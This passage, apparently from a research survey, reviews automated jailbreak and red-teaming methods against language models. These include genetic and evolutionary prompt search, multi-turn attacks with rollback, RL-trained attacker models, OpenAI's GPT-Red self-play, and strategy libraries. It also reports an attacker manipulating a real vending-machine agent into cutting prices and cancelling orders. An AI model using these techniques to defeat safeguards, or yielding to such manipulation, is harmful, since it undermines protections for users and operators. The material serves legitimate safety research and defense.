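The alternative arranges the templates in a family tree and applies the UCB rule at each level, starting from the original seeds. It sometimes selects an intermediate template instead of the newest one, and it counts a success for less when the template is many generations from its seed. Against Llama 2 7B, the best template succeeded on 29 of 100 requests when the search took seeds in turn, 37 when it picked them at random, 55 with the UCB rule alone, and 60 with the tree, a gain of only five requests.

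### Genetic search with token probabilities

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer need only the target's text, so they work with black-box access. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic search that also needs token probabilities, which makes it at least a grey-box method. A genetic search keeps a population of candidates, scores each one for fitness, and builds the next generation mainly from the fittest.

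AutoDAN's fitness score does not depend on a judge. The attacker chooses an opening that signals agreement, with tokens r₁ to r_k, and calculates how likely the target is to begin its answer that way:

fitness = Σ ln P(r_j | prompt, r₁, …, r_{j−1})

The sum runs over the tokens of the opening. A service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide the probabilities of these tokens, so Liu and colleagues ran the search on open models.

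AutoDAN starts with one hand-written jailbreak, which a language model rewrites into many versions. In each round, the fittest prompts are kept unchanged. The search also selects parents from the population, is more likely to choose fitter prompts, swaps sentences between them, and has a language model rewrite some of the results. It also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. It stops when the target's answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after a set number of rounds.

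The fitness score is a probability, so it can show which of two prompts came closer to working even when the target refused both. This helps with the problem Burzyński and colleagues identified, in which every candidate scores zero. But the score measures only how the answer is likely to begin. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 97.7% of 520 requests when answers were checked against a list of refusal phrases, and on 91.7% when a language model checked whether the answer addressed the request. On Llama 2 7B without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the figures were 60.8% and 65.6%. Liu and colleagues report that the search works poorly when Llama 2 has a strong system prompt.

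They also tested each prompt on the next 20 requests in the set, to see whether it worked beyond the request it had evolved for. Measured by the phrase list, the success rate fell from 97.7% to 81.0% on Vicuna and by more than half on the better-defended Llama 2, from 60.8% to 28.1%.

### Random variation

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends randomly altered copies of a request until the judge accepts an answer or the budget runs out. The outcome of one attempt does not affect how the next copy is altered. The method needs only black-box access.

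Successful Best-of-N prompts often fail when they are sent again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers sent successful prompts to the same models another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the text prompts produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, with averages ranging from 15% on two Gemini models to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, a prompt tended either to keep working or to keep failing. The researchers concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not find reliably harmful patterns.

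Any search that stops at the first success can select a prompt that worked only by chance. Chao et al. and Mehrotra et al. reduced this risk by setting the target's temperature to 0 where they could. An attacker who wants to reuse a scenario on a service with a higher temperature would have to repeat the successful prompt to learn how often it works.

Researchers have also tried to predict the success of Best-of-N at large N from a smaller number of attempts, often by fitting a power law. *Escaping Alignment* found that success does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported a switch to exponential behaviour at large N, which the paper found could result from the limited size of the test sets. A finite set has a hardest request, which succeeds with some probability p on each attempt. After enough attempts, this request accounts for most of the remaining failures, which then shrink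 in proportion to (1 − p)^N. A forecast from one set of requests may therefore fail on a larger set that contains harder ones.

### Attacks that unfold over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the scenario is a conversation rather than a single wrapper. Crescendo (Russinovich et al.) moves towards the request in small steps, each building on the target's last answer. X-Teaming (Rahman et al.) first plans a whole conversation, then improves individual messages that score badly and revises the plan when the conversation as a whole makes no progress. Both methods take a request as input, use the text of the target's answers, and stop when the judge accepts an answer or the turns run out.

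A refusal does more damage here than in PAIR, because it stays in the conversation and can make later refusals more likely. AJAR, the framework in which Dou and Yang rebuilt these attacks, can therefore delete a refused exchange from the history the target sees and continue from an earlier point. This rollback doesn't need token probabilities, but it needs control over the message history, which Wei and colleagues' strict black-box setting rules out. An attacker in that setting would have to open a new conversation and replay the earlier turns, and might not get the same answers.

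Dou and Yang tested AJAR on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful requests, allowing seven turns and up to three retries per turn. X-Teaming succeeded on 65% of the requests in its original form and 76% when run in AJAR. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. In 36 of those 47 successes, the conversation included at least one rollback, and Dou and Yang conclude that control over the history explains the gain. That is plausible, but they don't report a run with rollback switched off. Conversations about difficult requests contain more refusals, so they would include more rollbacks whether or not rollbacks helped.

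Crescendo changed less, succeeding on 91% of the requests in AJAR and 87.5% in PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit. Successful conversations averaged 3.4 turns in AJAR and 3.8 in PyRIT.

The same attacks had different success rates when the target had access to software tools. X-Teaming fell from 76% to 55.5% and Crescendo from 91% to 78%, while ActorAttack, which builds its questions around a chain of characters, rose from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on, but can make ActorAttack's scenario seem more concrete. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them separately. With tools, ActorAttack succeeded on 42 requests where it had previously failed, and failed on 32 where it had previously succeeded. A scenario's success can therefore depend on the target's working environment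 as well as on the target model.

### Evolutionary search in 2026

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method that needs only text. It avoids the token probabilities used by adaptive random search, one of the most successful earlier attacks. REPRO starts with 24 prompts and carries the best three into each new generation. A 7-billion-parameter model writes the replacements, either by changing one prompt or by combining the techniques of two or three. REPRO also gives partial credit to answers that come close to compliance, so the search has some guidance when every attempt fails.

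After a failure, REPRO sorts the refusal into one of six types and looks for strategies that might suit it. It then gives each strategy s a weight:

w_s = 0.4·p_s·(1 + q_s) + 0.4·r_s + 0.2·sqrt(ln N / n_s)

Here p_s is the strategy's estimated success rate, q_s is its average score, and r_s measures how closely its description matches the analysis of the latest failure. The last term is the exploration bonus from the UCB rule, where N is the total number of trials and n_s is the number that used this strategy. REPRO picks a strategy at random, with better odds for those with higher weights.

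REPRO had a 100% attack success rate on 50 requests against each of 36 models, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, all older than the leading models of late 2026. But each search continued until the judge accepted an answer or repeated restarts stopped helping, so the rate does not measure how often REPRO succeeds within a fixed number of queries. In the 211 searches for which Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query records, the median was 24 queries, the mean was 161 and the maximum was 5,589.

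The median equals the size of the starting population, so more than half of the searches succeeded before any evolution. Up to eight of the 24 starting prompts could come from attacks that had worked earlier on other requests, and REPRO also keeps its strategies from one target to the next. The results for the 36 models are therefore not independent tests of the search.

The 100% figure also depends on a single judge, which both steered the search and decided the final result. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison of three judges on 365 answers, this one was more lenient than GPT-4, although they describe it as the strictest of the three. It counted 237 answers as successes, while GPT-4 counted 189. In 54 of the 60 cases where the two disagreed, only REPRO's judge recorded a success.

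A more informative test removed one component at a time. It started with no saved attacks and allowed 100 rounds for each of 50 requests. The table gives the success rates.

| Version of REPRO | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 98% |
| Without analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |
| Without combining prompts | 90% | 90% |
| With strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
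| Without carrying over the best prompts | 90% | 94% |

Each version ran only once, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis of refusals, the only component meant to work out why an attempt failed, made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it may need longer searches to show a benefit. In searches of this length, REPRO did about as well without it, by recombining and keeping whatever scored best.

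They also evolved single prompts that each worked on all 50 requests, which took 26 rounds against Qwen3 8B and 193 against Llama 3.1 8B. They tested these prompts only on the 50 requests used in the search, so the results don't show whether the prompts would work on others.

### How able the attacker is

In most of these methods a language model writes the prompts, so the results depend on that model too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by running PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack with more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. Safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers, so they first removed that training from the 22 attacker models. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

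An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' abilities. The team expressed this with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches a scale from 0 to 1 so that it has no upper or lower limit:

logit(ASR) = k·[logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

Here a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions. The median fit across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker scoring 0.62, about the score of the strongest attacker in the study, would be expected to succeed on about 68% of requests against a target scoring 0.40, about 31% against one scoring 0.62, and about 9% against one scoring 0.80. These rates are for the best of the attacks, with up to 25 attempts per request.

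Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their ability scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues think is probably due to unusually heavy safety training. They left all four out when they calculated the median. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social-science subjects than with their scores in science and engineering. This might mean that persuasion matters, but able models tend to do well in every subject, and the correlation does not establish a cause.

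The attacker's ability may also explain some of the differences between methods. Crescendo generally did worse than PAIR and TAP when given the same number of queries, although it did better against some of the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's strong original results to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of attacker. When the team ran PAIR with the same attacker and different judges, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. In this experiment, more accurate scores did not lead the attacker to write better prompts. A better judge helped only in picking out the most promising prompt afterwards.

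A fixed prompt has the same chance of success against a given target whoever wrote it. But in PAIR, TAP and the multi-turn methods, an attacker model writes a new version of a scenario for each request, and a more capable model may write a better one. The success rate for role play, for example, can change with the attacker model even if the target, the requests and the judge stay the same. GPTFuzzer's templates avoid this problem once the search is over, because anyone can insert a new request into them without an attacker model.

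## Training an attacker model on attack outcomes

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model's weights unchanged, so the attacker does not improve from one request to the next. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to adjust those weights, which makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. The trained attacker can then write a prompt for a new request without starting a new search.

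### The judge's score as a reward

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one of the first attackers of this kind. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and the attacker was another copy of Gopher. The attacker generated questions to open a conversation, and a smaller model classified the replies as offensive or not. Any question that drew an offensive reply counted as a success, so the search was broader than one for jailbreak scenarios, which aims to get a particular request answered.

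Without any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. The team first trained it to imitate the questions that had worked, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −ln(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. This reward rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 0.69 at r = 0.5 to 4.6 at r = 0.99.

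An attacker that cares only about reward can drift into gibberish or settle on a single prompt. Perez and colleagues therefore penalised it for moving away from the model it started as. In general form, the objective is:

maximise over π: E[ R(y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the attacker's probability distribution over prompts, π_ref is the starting model's distribution, and R(y) is the reward for the target's answer y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized.

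With the weakest penalty the team tried, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often worked. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply.

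### Why attackers repeat themselves

The objective itself explains part of this repetition. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the distribution that maximises it:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp( R̄(x) / β )

R̄(x) is the average reward for prompt x. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two prompts, whose average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 1, the ideal attacker is only about 1.35 times as likely to write the first as the second. With β = 0.1, it is about 20 times as likely. A low β therefore concentrates the attacker on the prompts with the highest average rewards, while a high β keeps it close to a starting model that may be poor at attacking.

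Training can make the attacker even narrower than this ideal, because the attacker learns only from prompts it has written. Once it finds a few that work, it writes them more often and has fewer chances to discover others that would work just as well.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, responded by adding two kinds of term to the objective:

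maximise over π: E[ R(y) − λ_E·ln π(x) + Σ λᵢ·Bᵢ(x) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The term −λ_E·ln π(x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for writing prompts to which it assigns low probability. The terms Bᵢ(x) are novelty rewards, which compare a prompt with everything the attacker has written so far in training. One is based on shared runs of words, and the other on embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. The λ values set the weight of each term.

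An entropy bonus doesn't depend on which prompts came before, so an attacker can earn it by choosing at random among the same few prompts. A novelty reward shrinks with each repetition, so the attacker eventually has to write something else. In an experiment where the target continued film reviews, the entropy bonus alone did not reduce the overlap in wording, while novelty rewards reduced it substantially. Hong and colleagues also tried several KL penalties, none of which gave both high success and high diversity, and higher sampling temperatures, which increased diversity much less than novelty rewards did.

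Novelty rewards also raised the success rate against two instruction-tuned models, probably because the attacker found prompts that a narrower search would have missed. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, an attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that led to answers a classifier labelled toxic. But the published examples look harmless. In one, the model tells the user that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% chance of being toxic. A novelty reward encourages the attacker to find new classifier errors as well as new failures by the target model.

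### Hardening the target during the search

Yun and colleagues found that attacker models trained with diversity objectives still produced prompts on only a few easy subjects. One of these models was a GFlowNet, which learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of seeking only the highest reward. Many of its prompts were rewordings of a request to find out where someone lived. The embeddings of these rewordings were far enough apart to count as diverse, so the team also measured diversity by the category of harm each prompt involved.

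Their method, Active Attacks, changes the target instead of the reward formula. The team periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts then stop producing rewards, so the search moves towards other weaknesses. The team also resets the attacker to its starting weights so that it doesn't keep generating the same kinds of prompts. Diversity stopped increasing after about five rounds, and training the target added about 6% to the running time.

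To compare the two sets of prompts, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks. They then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded in 31.28% of attempts and the GFlowNet in 0.07%, which Yun and colleagues present as a gain of more than 400 times. These figures show that the Active Attacks prompts cover most of what the GFlowNet's prompts contain and a good deal more. Because they come from differently trained targets, they don't show that any single target became 400 times easier to attack.

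The prompts also worked well for training models to refuse attacks. The team trained four small models to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked them with prompts from all the methods. Before this training, the models resisted 39.6% of attacks on average. They resisted 99.7% after training on prompts from Active Attacks, 91.0% after training on prompts from the GFlowNet, and 82.9% after training on prompts from an attacker with novelty rewards. The test somewhat favours Active Attacks, because some of the test prompts came from its own attacker. The one trained model that the team checked kept its scores on six tests of general ability, but none of those tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

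### When every attempt fails

All these attackers had some early successes to learn from. Against a well-defended target, an attacker may have none. The training algorithm that Burzyński and colleagues use shows why this stops learning. It takes a group of prompts for the same request and compares each score sᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of prompt i = (sᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

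Suppose an attacker writes four prompts about mending an umbrella, and a judge scores them 0, 0, 0 and 60 out of 100. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is about 26. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first three prompts an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth an advantage of 1.73, so training makes prompts like the fourth more likely. If the target refuses all four, the scores are all the same, so every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing, which is known as the sparse-reward problem.

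Both of the following solutions start with a version of the target that refuses less often, and both need more than black-box access.

Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce proposed the propensity bound in 2025. A summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers show a given behaviour. The researchers used it to train attacker models to write realistic prompts, and found that open models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking messages.

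The idea is to collect answers from the more compliant version and then ask how likely the original target would have been to give them. Let p(y | x) be the original target's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the modified version's. If the scores S(y) are positive, a standard inequality gives:

ln E_p[ S(y) ] ≥ E_q[ ln S(y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) ]

The left side is the logarithm of the average score on the original target, which the attacker is meant to raise. The right side uses only answers from the modified version. It rewards a prompt for producing high-scoring answers, and lowers the reward if the original target would have been much less likely to give them.

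In an invented example, the modified version always gives the same useful answer about umbrella repair, which scores 1. The original target gives that answer with probability 1 in 1,000 after one prompt and 1 in 100,000 after another. If the attacker sends each prompt to the original target once, both will almost certainly score 0. The bound is ln(0.001) = −6.9 for the first prompt and ln(0.00001) = −11.5 for the second, so it shows which prompt came closer. But the bound may be far below the true value, because the original target may comply in ways that the modified version rarely does.

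### A curriculum of weakened targets

Burzyński and colleagues' alternative, Curriculum of Models, has the attacker practise on a series of increasingly difficult targets. The team first trains an adapter, a compact set of changes to the target's weights that makes it answer nearly everything. It then adds the adapter at decreasing strength:

W_k = W₀ + (k / K)·ΔW, for k = K, K − 1, …, 0

W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the adapter's changes. With the team's usual setting of K = 5, the attacker is first trained against a target with the adapter at full strength, then at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and finally against the original model. It moves to the next target when the average score in a group of prompts reaches 60 out of 100. The score typically falls after each move and then recovers.

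With K = 2, the adapter drops from half strength to nothing in one step, and all three training runs failed after reaching the original target. With the smaller steps of K = 5 or K = 10, the runs succeeded consistently.

The team compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training on the original target. In the first experiment, each attacker learned to get an answer to one dangerous request. The team chose requests that had never succeeded in thousands of earlier attempts, four for each of three targets: Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, the same model without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 settings.

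The curriculum's lead over the other methods varied from negligible to very large. Its success rate ranged from under 0.5% in two settings to 61% in the best one, and some individual runs never succeeded. Each of the other methods reached at least 1% in only one setting.

In the second experiment, each attacker trained on eight requests together and was then tested on 39 held-out requests. The propensity bound did best. The table gives average success rates on the held-out requests, with one attempt per prompt.

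| Target | Direct training | Curriculum of Models | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b. A mixed set of requests may itself act as a curriculum, because the attacker can learn on the easy requests before it makes progress on the hard ones. That would also explain why direct training did well here but had succeeded on only one of the four single requests for the same target.

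The propensity bound's failures on single requests are harder to explain. Often the attacker model kept refusing to write attacks. On one of these requests, the team removed the attacker's refusals before training, and one run in three succeeded. Quadrupling the number of prompts in each training step produced no successes. The two experiments therefore don't show which method is better in general. They also cover only one attacker model and a narrow range of requests.

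Successful attackers often produced similar scenarios. They gave the target the role of an expert, professor or tutor and presented the request as teaching or research. In one run, the prompts shifted during training from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones. The similarity suggests that something in these scenarios reliably earned rewards, but all the attackers started from the same model, Qwen3.5 9B, and may have shared its tendencies. The judge also required detailed technical answers, which an academic setting tends to encourage whether or not it makes refusal less likely.

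### Which parts of the search matter

Reinforcement learning can also train a program that only chooses how to edit a prompt, while a separate language model does the writing. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, examined which design choices affected the success of such a system. Their program chose among the same five kinds of edit as GPTFuzzer, and each template went through a series of edits, called an episode.

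The reward depended on how closely the target's answer resembled a reference answer from a model with little safety training. The dense reward was the average similarity, a number between 0 and 1. The sparse reward was 1 if the similarity was above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the target's answer reached the same threshold and contained no refusal words. The table gives average success rates for four small open models.

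| Target | Plain requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues name dense rewards and long episodes as the main drivers of success, but sparse rewards did better on two of the four targets, and by larger margins than dense rewards did on the other two. They suggest that sparse rewards do worse against targets that refuse more often, because successes are then too rare to learn from. When they added separate safety filters to the targets, dense rewards did better in every combination, as expected under this hypothesis. The results for plain requests fit the hypothesis less well. Qwen3 4B answered fewer of them than Llama 3.2 3B, yet sparse rewards worked much better on Qwen, although both estimates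 are uncertain.

Episode length had no consistent effect either. Longer episodes helped against the two Llama models, five steps worked best against Qwen3 4B, and length made little difference against Tiny Aya. Increasing the number of possible edits from five to ten lowered success, probably because the program had more options to test with the same amount of training. Twenty training requests worked better than five or the full set of 520.

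These results can help someone build a more efficient attacker. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call their analysis mechanistic, but they examine how the attack works, not how the target does. They vary the attacker's reward, edits and training, and measure how often the target complies. A dense reward may help the program find a successful template sooner, but the same template would work just as well if a person had written it. The comparison explains why the search found that template, but not why the target complied with it.

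### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI described the largest attacker training run that any developer had published. OpenAI created the attacker, GPT-Red, by training GPT-5.5 further, with roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The training used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defender models learn at the same time. Each round has five steps.

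1. The training program picks a defender, an ordinary task for it and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
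4. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes the task.
5. Training updates both models.

Requiring the defender to complete its task discourages it from becoming safe by refusing everything. In self-play, much as in Active Attacks, the attacker has to look for a new attack when the defender learns to resist the current one. The attacker made crude attempts to override instructions early in training and developed more elaborate deceptions later.

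In early self-play experiments with one defender, OpenAI found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using a varied group of defenders encouraged it to probe for each one's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks it designed for one often failed on the others.

GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from a setting that suits it. OpenAI took the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, and they already specified the situation and the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red, which had trained for this kind of testing, did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

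The attacker also succeeded outside these tests, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, it attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a costly new product and sell it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

### Repair without an explanation

GPT-5.6 is strong evidence that developers can fix a weakness without first understanding why an attack works. OpenAI trained it to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and nobody first had to identify what in each attack had misled the earlier models. Developers can also start a repair from a stated account of the conditions that enable an attack.

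OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that differed from its training examples. It sorted one collection of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out some sets of tasks and the whole field of software agents from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time.

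The largest gain was on attacks that imitate the target's own written reasoning so that the target treats an outsider's instruction as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in much besides this training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to GPT-Red. In a smaller, controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

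The evidence is much weaker for jailbreak scenarios. Most of the published tests concern prompt injection, where the defender can follow the fairly simple rule of not obeying instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. A jailbreak comes from the user, who normally has that authority, and the same technical question may be legitimate in one case and dangerous in another. OpenAI built training tasks for jailbreaks, with a reward that rose as the answer came closer to the most harmful one possible. But it reports that GPT-Red has had less training on them, and its results for GPT-5.6 don't show how much that training helped.

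We also can't tell from the scores what GPT-5.6 learned. It may have learned to check who is entitled to give an instruction, or it may recognise the many kinds of deception that GPT-Red uses. Either could produce high scores on new attacks from GPT-Red. But if a person invented a deception unlike any in the training data, a model that checks authority should resist it, while one that recognises familiar tricks might not.

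## Storing, ranking and reusing scenarios that worked

PAIR and TAP produce a separate prompt for each request they solve, which is little help with other requests. Other methods save something more general that can make later searches easier.

| What the attacker keeps | How the attacker uses it on a new request |
|---|---|
| Finished prompts | Sends them again, or has a model rewrite them |
| Templates | Inserts the request into the slot |
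| An archive sorted by type | Picks an entry and adapts it to another type |
| Named strategies | Looks one up and has a model apply it |
| A program that writes attacks | Runs the program to produce new prompts |

In the umbrella example, the attacker could keep the exact catalogue form that got an answer about the bent rib, the same form with a blank where any question can go, or only the advice "present the question as a museum form". The advice is the easiest to reuse but the furthest from what the search measured.

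### Patterns mined from prompts found online

An attacker can start a library without running a search, because people have already published many jailbreaks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly by relying on users' own labels. They compared the wording of every pair of jailbreak prompts, linked the similar pairs, and used an algorithm to find 131 densely linked groups. They then read the 11 largest groups and named them. Prompts in one group, for instance, give the model a character to play, and those in another set the request in a fictional world.

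Grouping prompts by wording shows what people copy, which may differ from what works. The team tested five prompts from each of the 11 groups on 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5 they succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups did nearly as well, at 64.4%, so a pattern's popularity was a poor guide to its success. On questions about political lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%, mainly because some gave the model a role that didn't fit the question. Jailbreaks were about 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, but longer jailbreaks were not significantly more successful.

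*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looks for smaller units, called tactics, in real conversations with chatbots. The researchers took conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, sent the users' prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful answers. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated each prompt into a plain request and the tactics around it. For each tactic, it quoted the relevant passage, gave a reason for identifying the tactic, and wrote a definition if the tactic was new.

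This produced 105,438 examples of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers merged them into 5,688 clusters by comparing their definitions instead of their names, because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition.

For a new request, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and has a language model rewrite the request with them. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or harmless. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one successful attack for 79.9% of requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. WildTeaming found more varied attacks. Its success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks within 30 attempts averaged 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

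### One place for each type of attack

Random sampling produces variety but doesn't improve the stored entries. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found for each of many types. Its archive is a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten attack styles, such as role play, with one prompt in each cell. Each round has four steps.

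1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts do poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's kind of harm and then its attack style. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer several times with the answer to the cell's current prompt. If the new answer wins most of the comparisons as the more harmful one, the new prompt takes the cell.

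An archive for the umbrella example might have questions as rows and scenarios as columns. This grid shows what could happen to four cells over several rounds if each new prompt is compared five times.

| | Short story | Museum catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | Old prompt stays: the new one won 1 of 5 comparisons | New prompt replaces the old one: it won 4 of 5 |
| Repair | New prompt goes in: the cell was empty | Old prompt stays: the new one won 2 of 5 |

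A prompt competes only for its own cell, so the archive keeps the story about repair that filled the empty cell, even though the losing story about folding may have drawn a better answer. This protects types of attack that work poorly at first, and their prompts can serve as starting points for other cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues generated every prompt from scratch instead, the search did worse.

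After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive worked. But the label on a cell records what the program asked the rewriting model to produce, and no classifier checks the style of the resulting prompt. Without the similarity filter in step 2, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search had begun to reuse effective prompts across many cells. If nearly the same prompt works under several style labels, those labels are unlikely to explain its success.

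The grid also has no place for a scenario outside the styles the researchers listed, and each entry includes its own request. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the method on requests that someone else had chosen, generating 1,000 prompts for 100 specific requests. With four answers per prompt, one classifier found successes for 41 of the requests and another for only 7. An archive full of successful prompts may therefore help only a little with a particular request.

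### From logged attempts to named strategies

In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents the categories. Unlike the earlier AutoDAN, this method needs only the target model's text output. It builds and uses a library of strategies as follows.

1. The attacker makes many attempts at a starting set of 50 requests, and the program logs each prompt, answer and score.
2. The program draws two records from the log. If one scored higher, a summariser model compares the prompts, then names and defines the strategy that seems to have made the difference.
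3. The program converts the lower-scoring answer into an embedding and files the strategy under it, along with the gain in score.
4. For a new request, the attacker first tries a prompt without any strategy. The program looks for stored answers that resemble the target's reply, and from those entries it retrieves the strategies with the largest gains.
5. If the best gain is above 5 points, the attacker uses that strategy. If it is between 2 and 5, the attacker can combine several. If it is below 2, the program tells the attacker to avoid these strategies and find another.

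Suppose a short story about mending an umbrella scored 2, and a catalogue entry laid out as a form scored 8. The summariser might label the improvement "museum form" and store it with a gain of 6. When the target later refuses a question about the canopy in words similar to its earlier refusal, the program retrieves "museum form". This assumes that what overcame one refusal may overcome another like it.

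Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the score when added to a prompt. Taken literally, this is a causal claim, but the procedure shows only that one prompt scored higher than another. The story and the catalogue entry differ in setting, layout and probably length. The summariser has to guess which difference raised the score, and the program doesn't test that guess by adding a form to the story.

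The library was still useful. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight models, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, the next best method. In a version with a smaller attacker model, successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. These counts exclude the queries used to build the library. After the starting set, the attacker worked through 400 more requests five times, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass, or as many as 300,000 queries. The main test then used the same 400 requests.

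### Skills and programs

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores each strategy as a skill, a file that describes what the strategy does, when to use it and how to carry it out. It starts with 16 skills taken from earlier papers, code and websites. For each request, the program ranks the skills by their past scores on the same category of harm, with a UCB bonus for those it has seldom tried, and uses up to ten of them.

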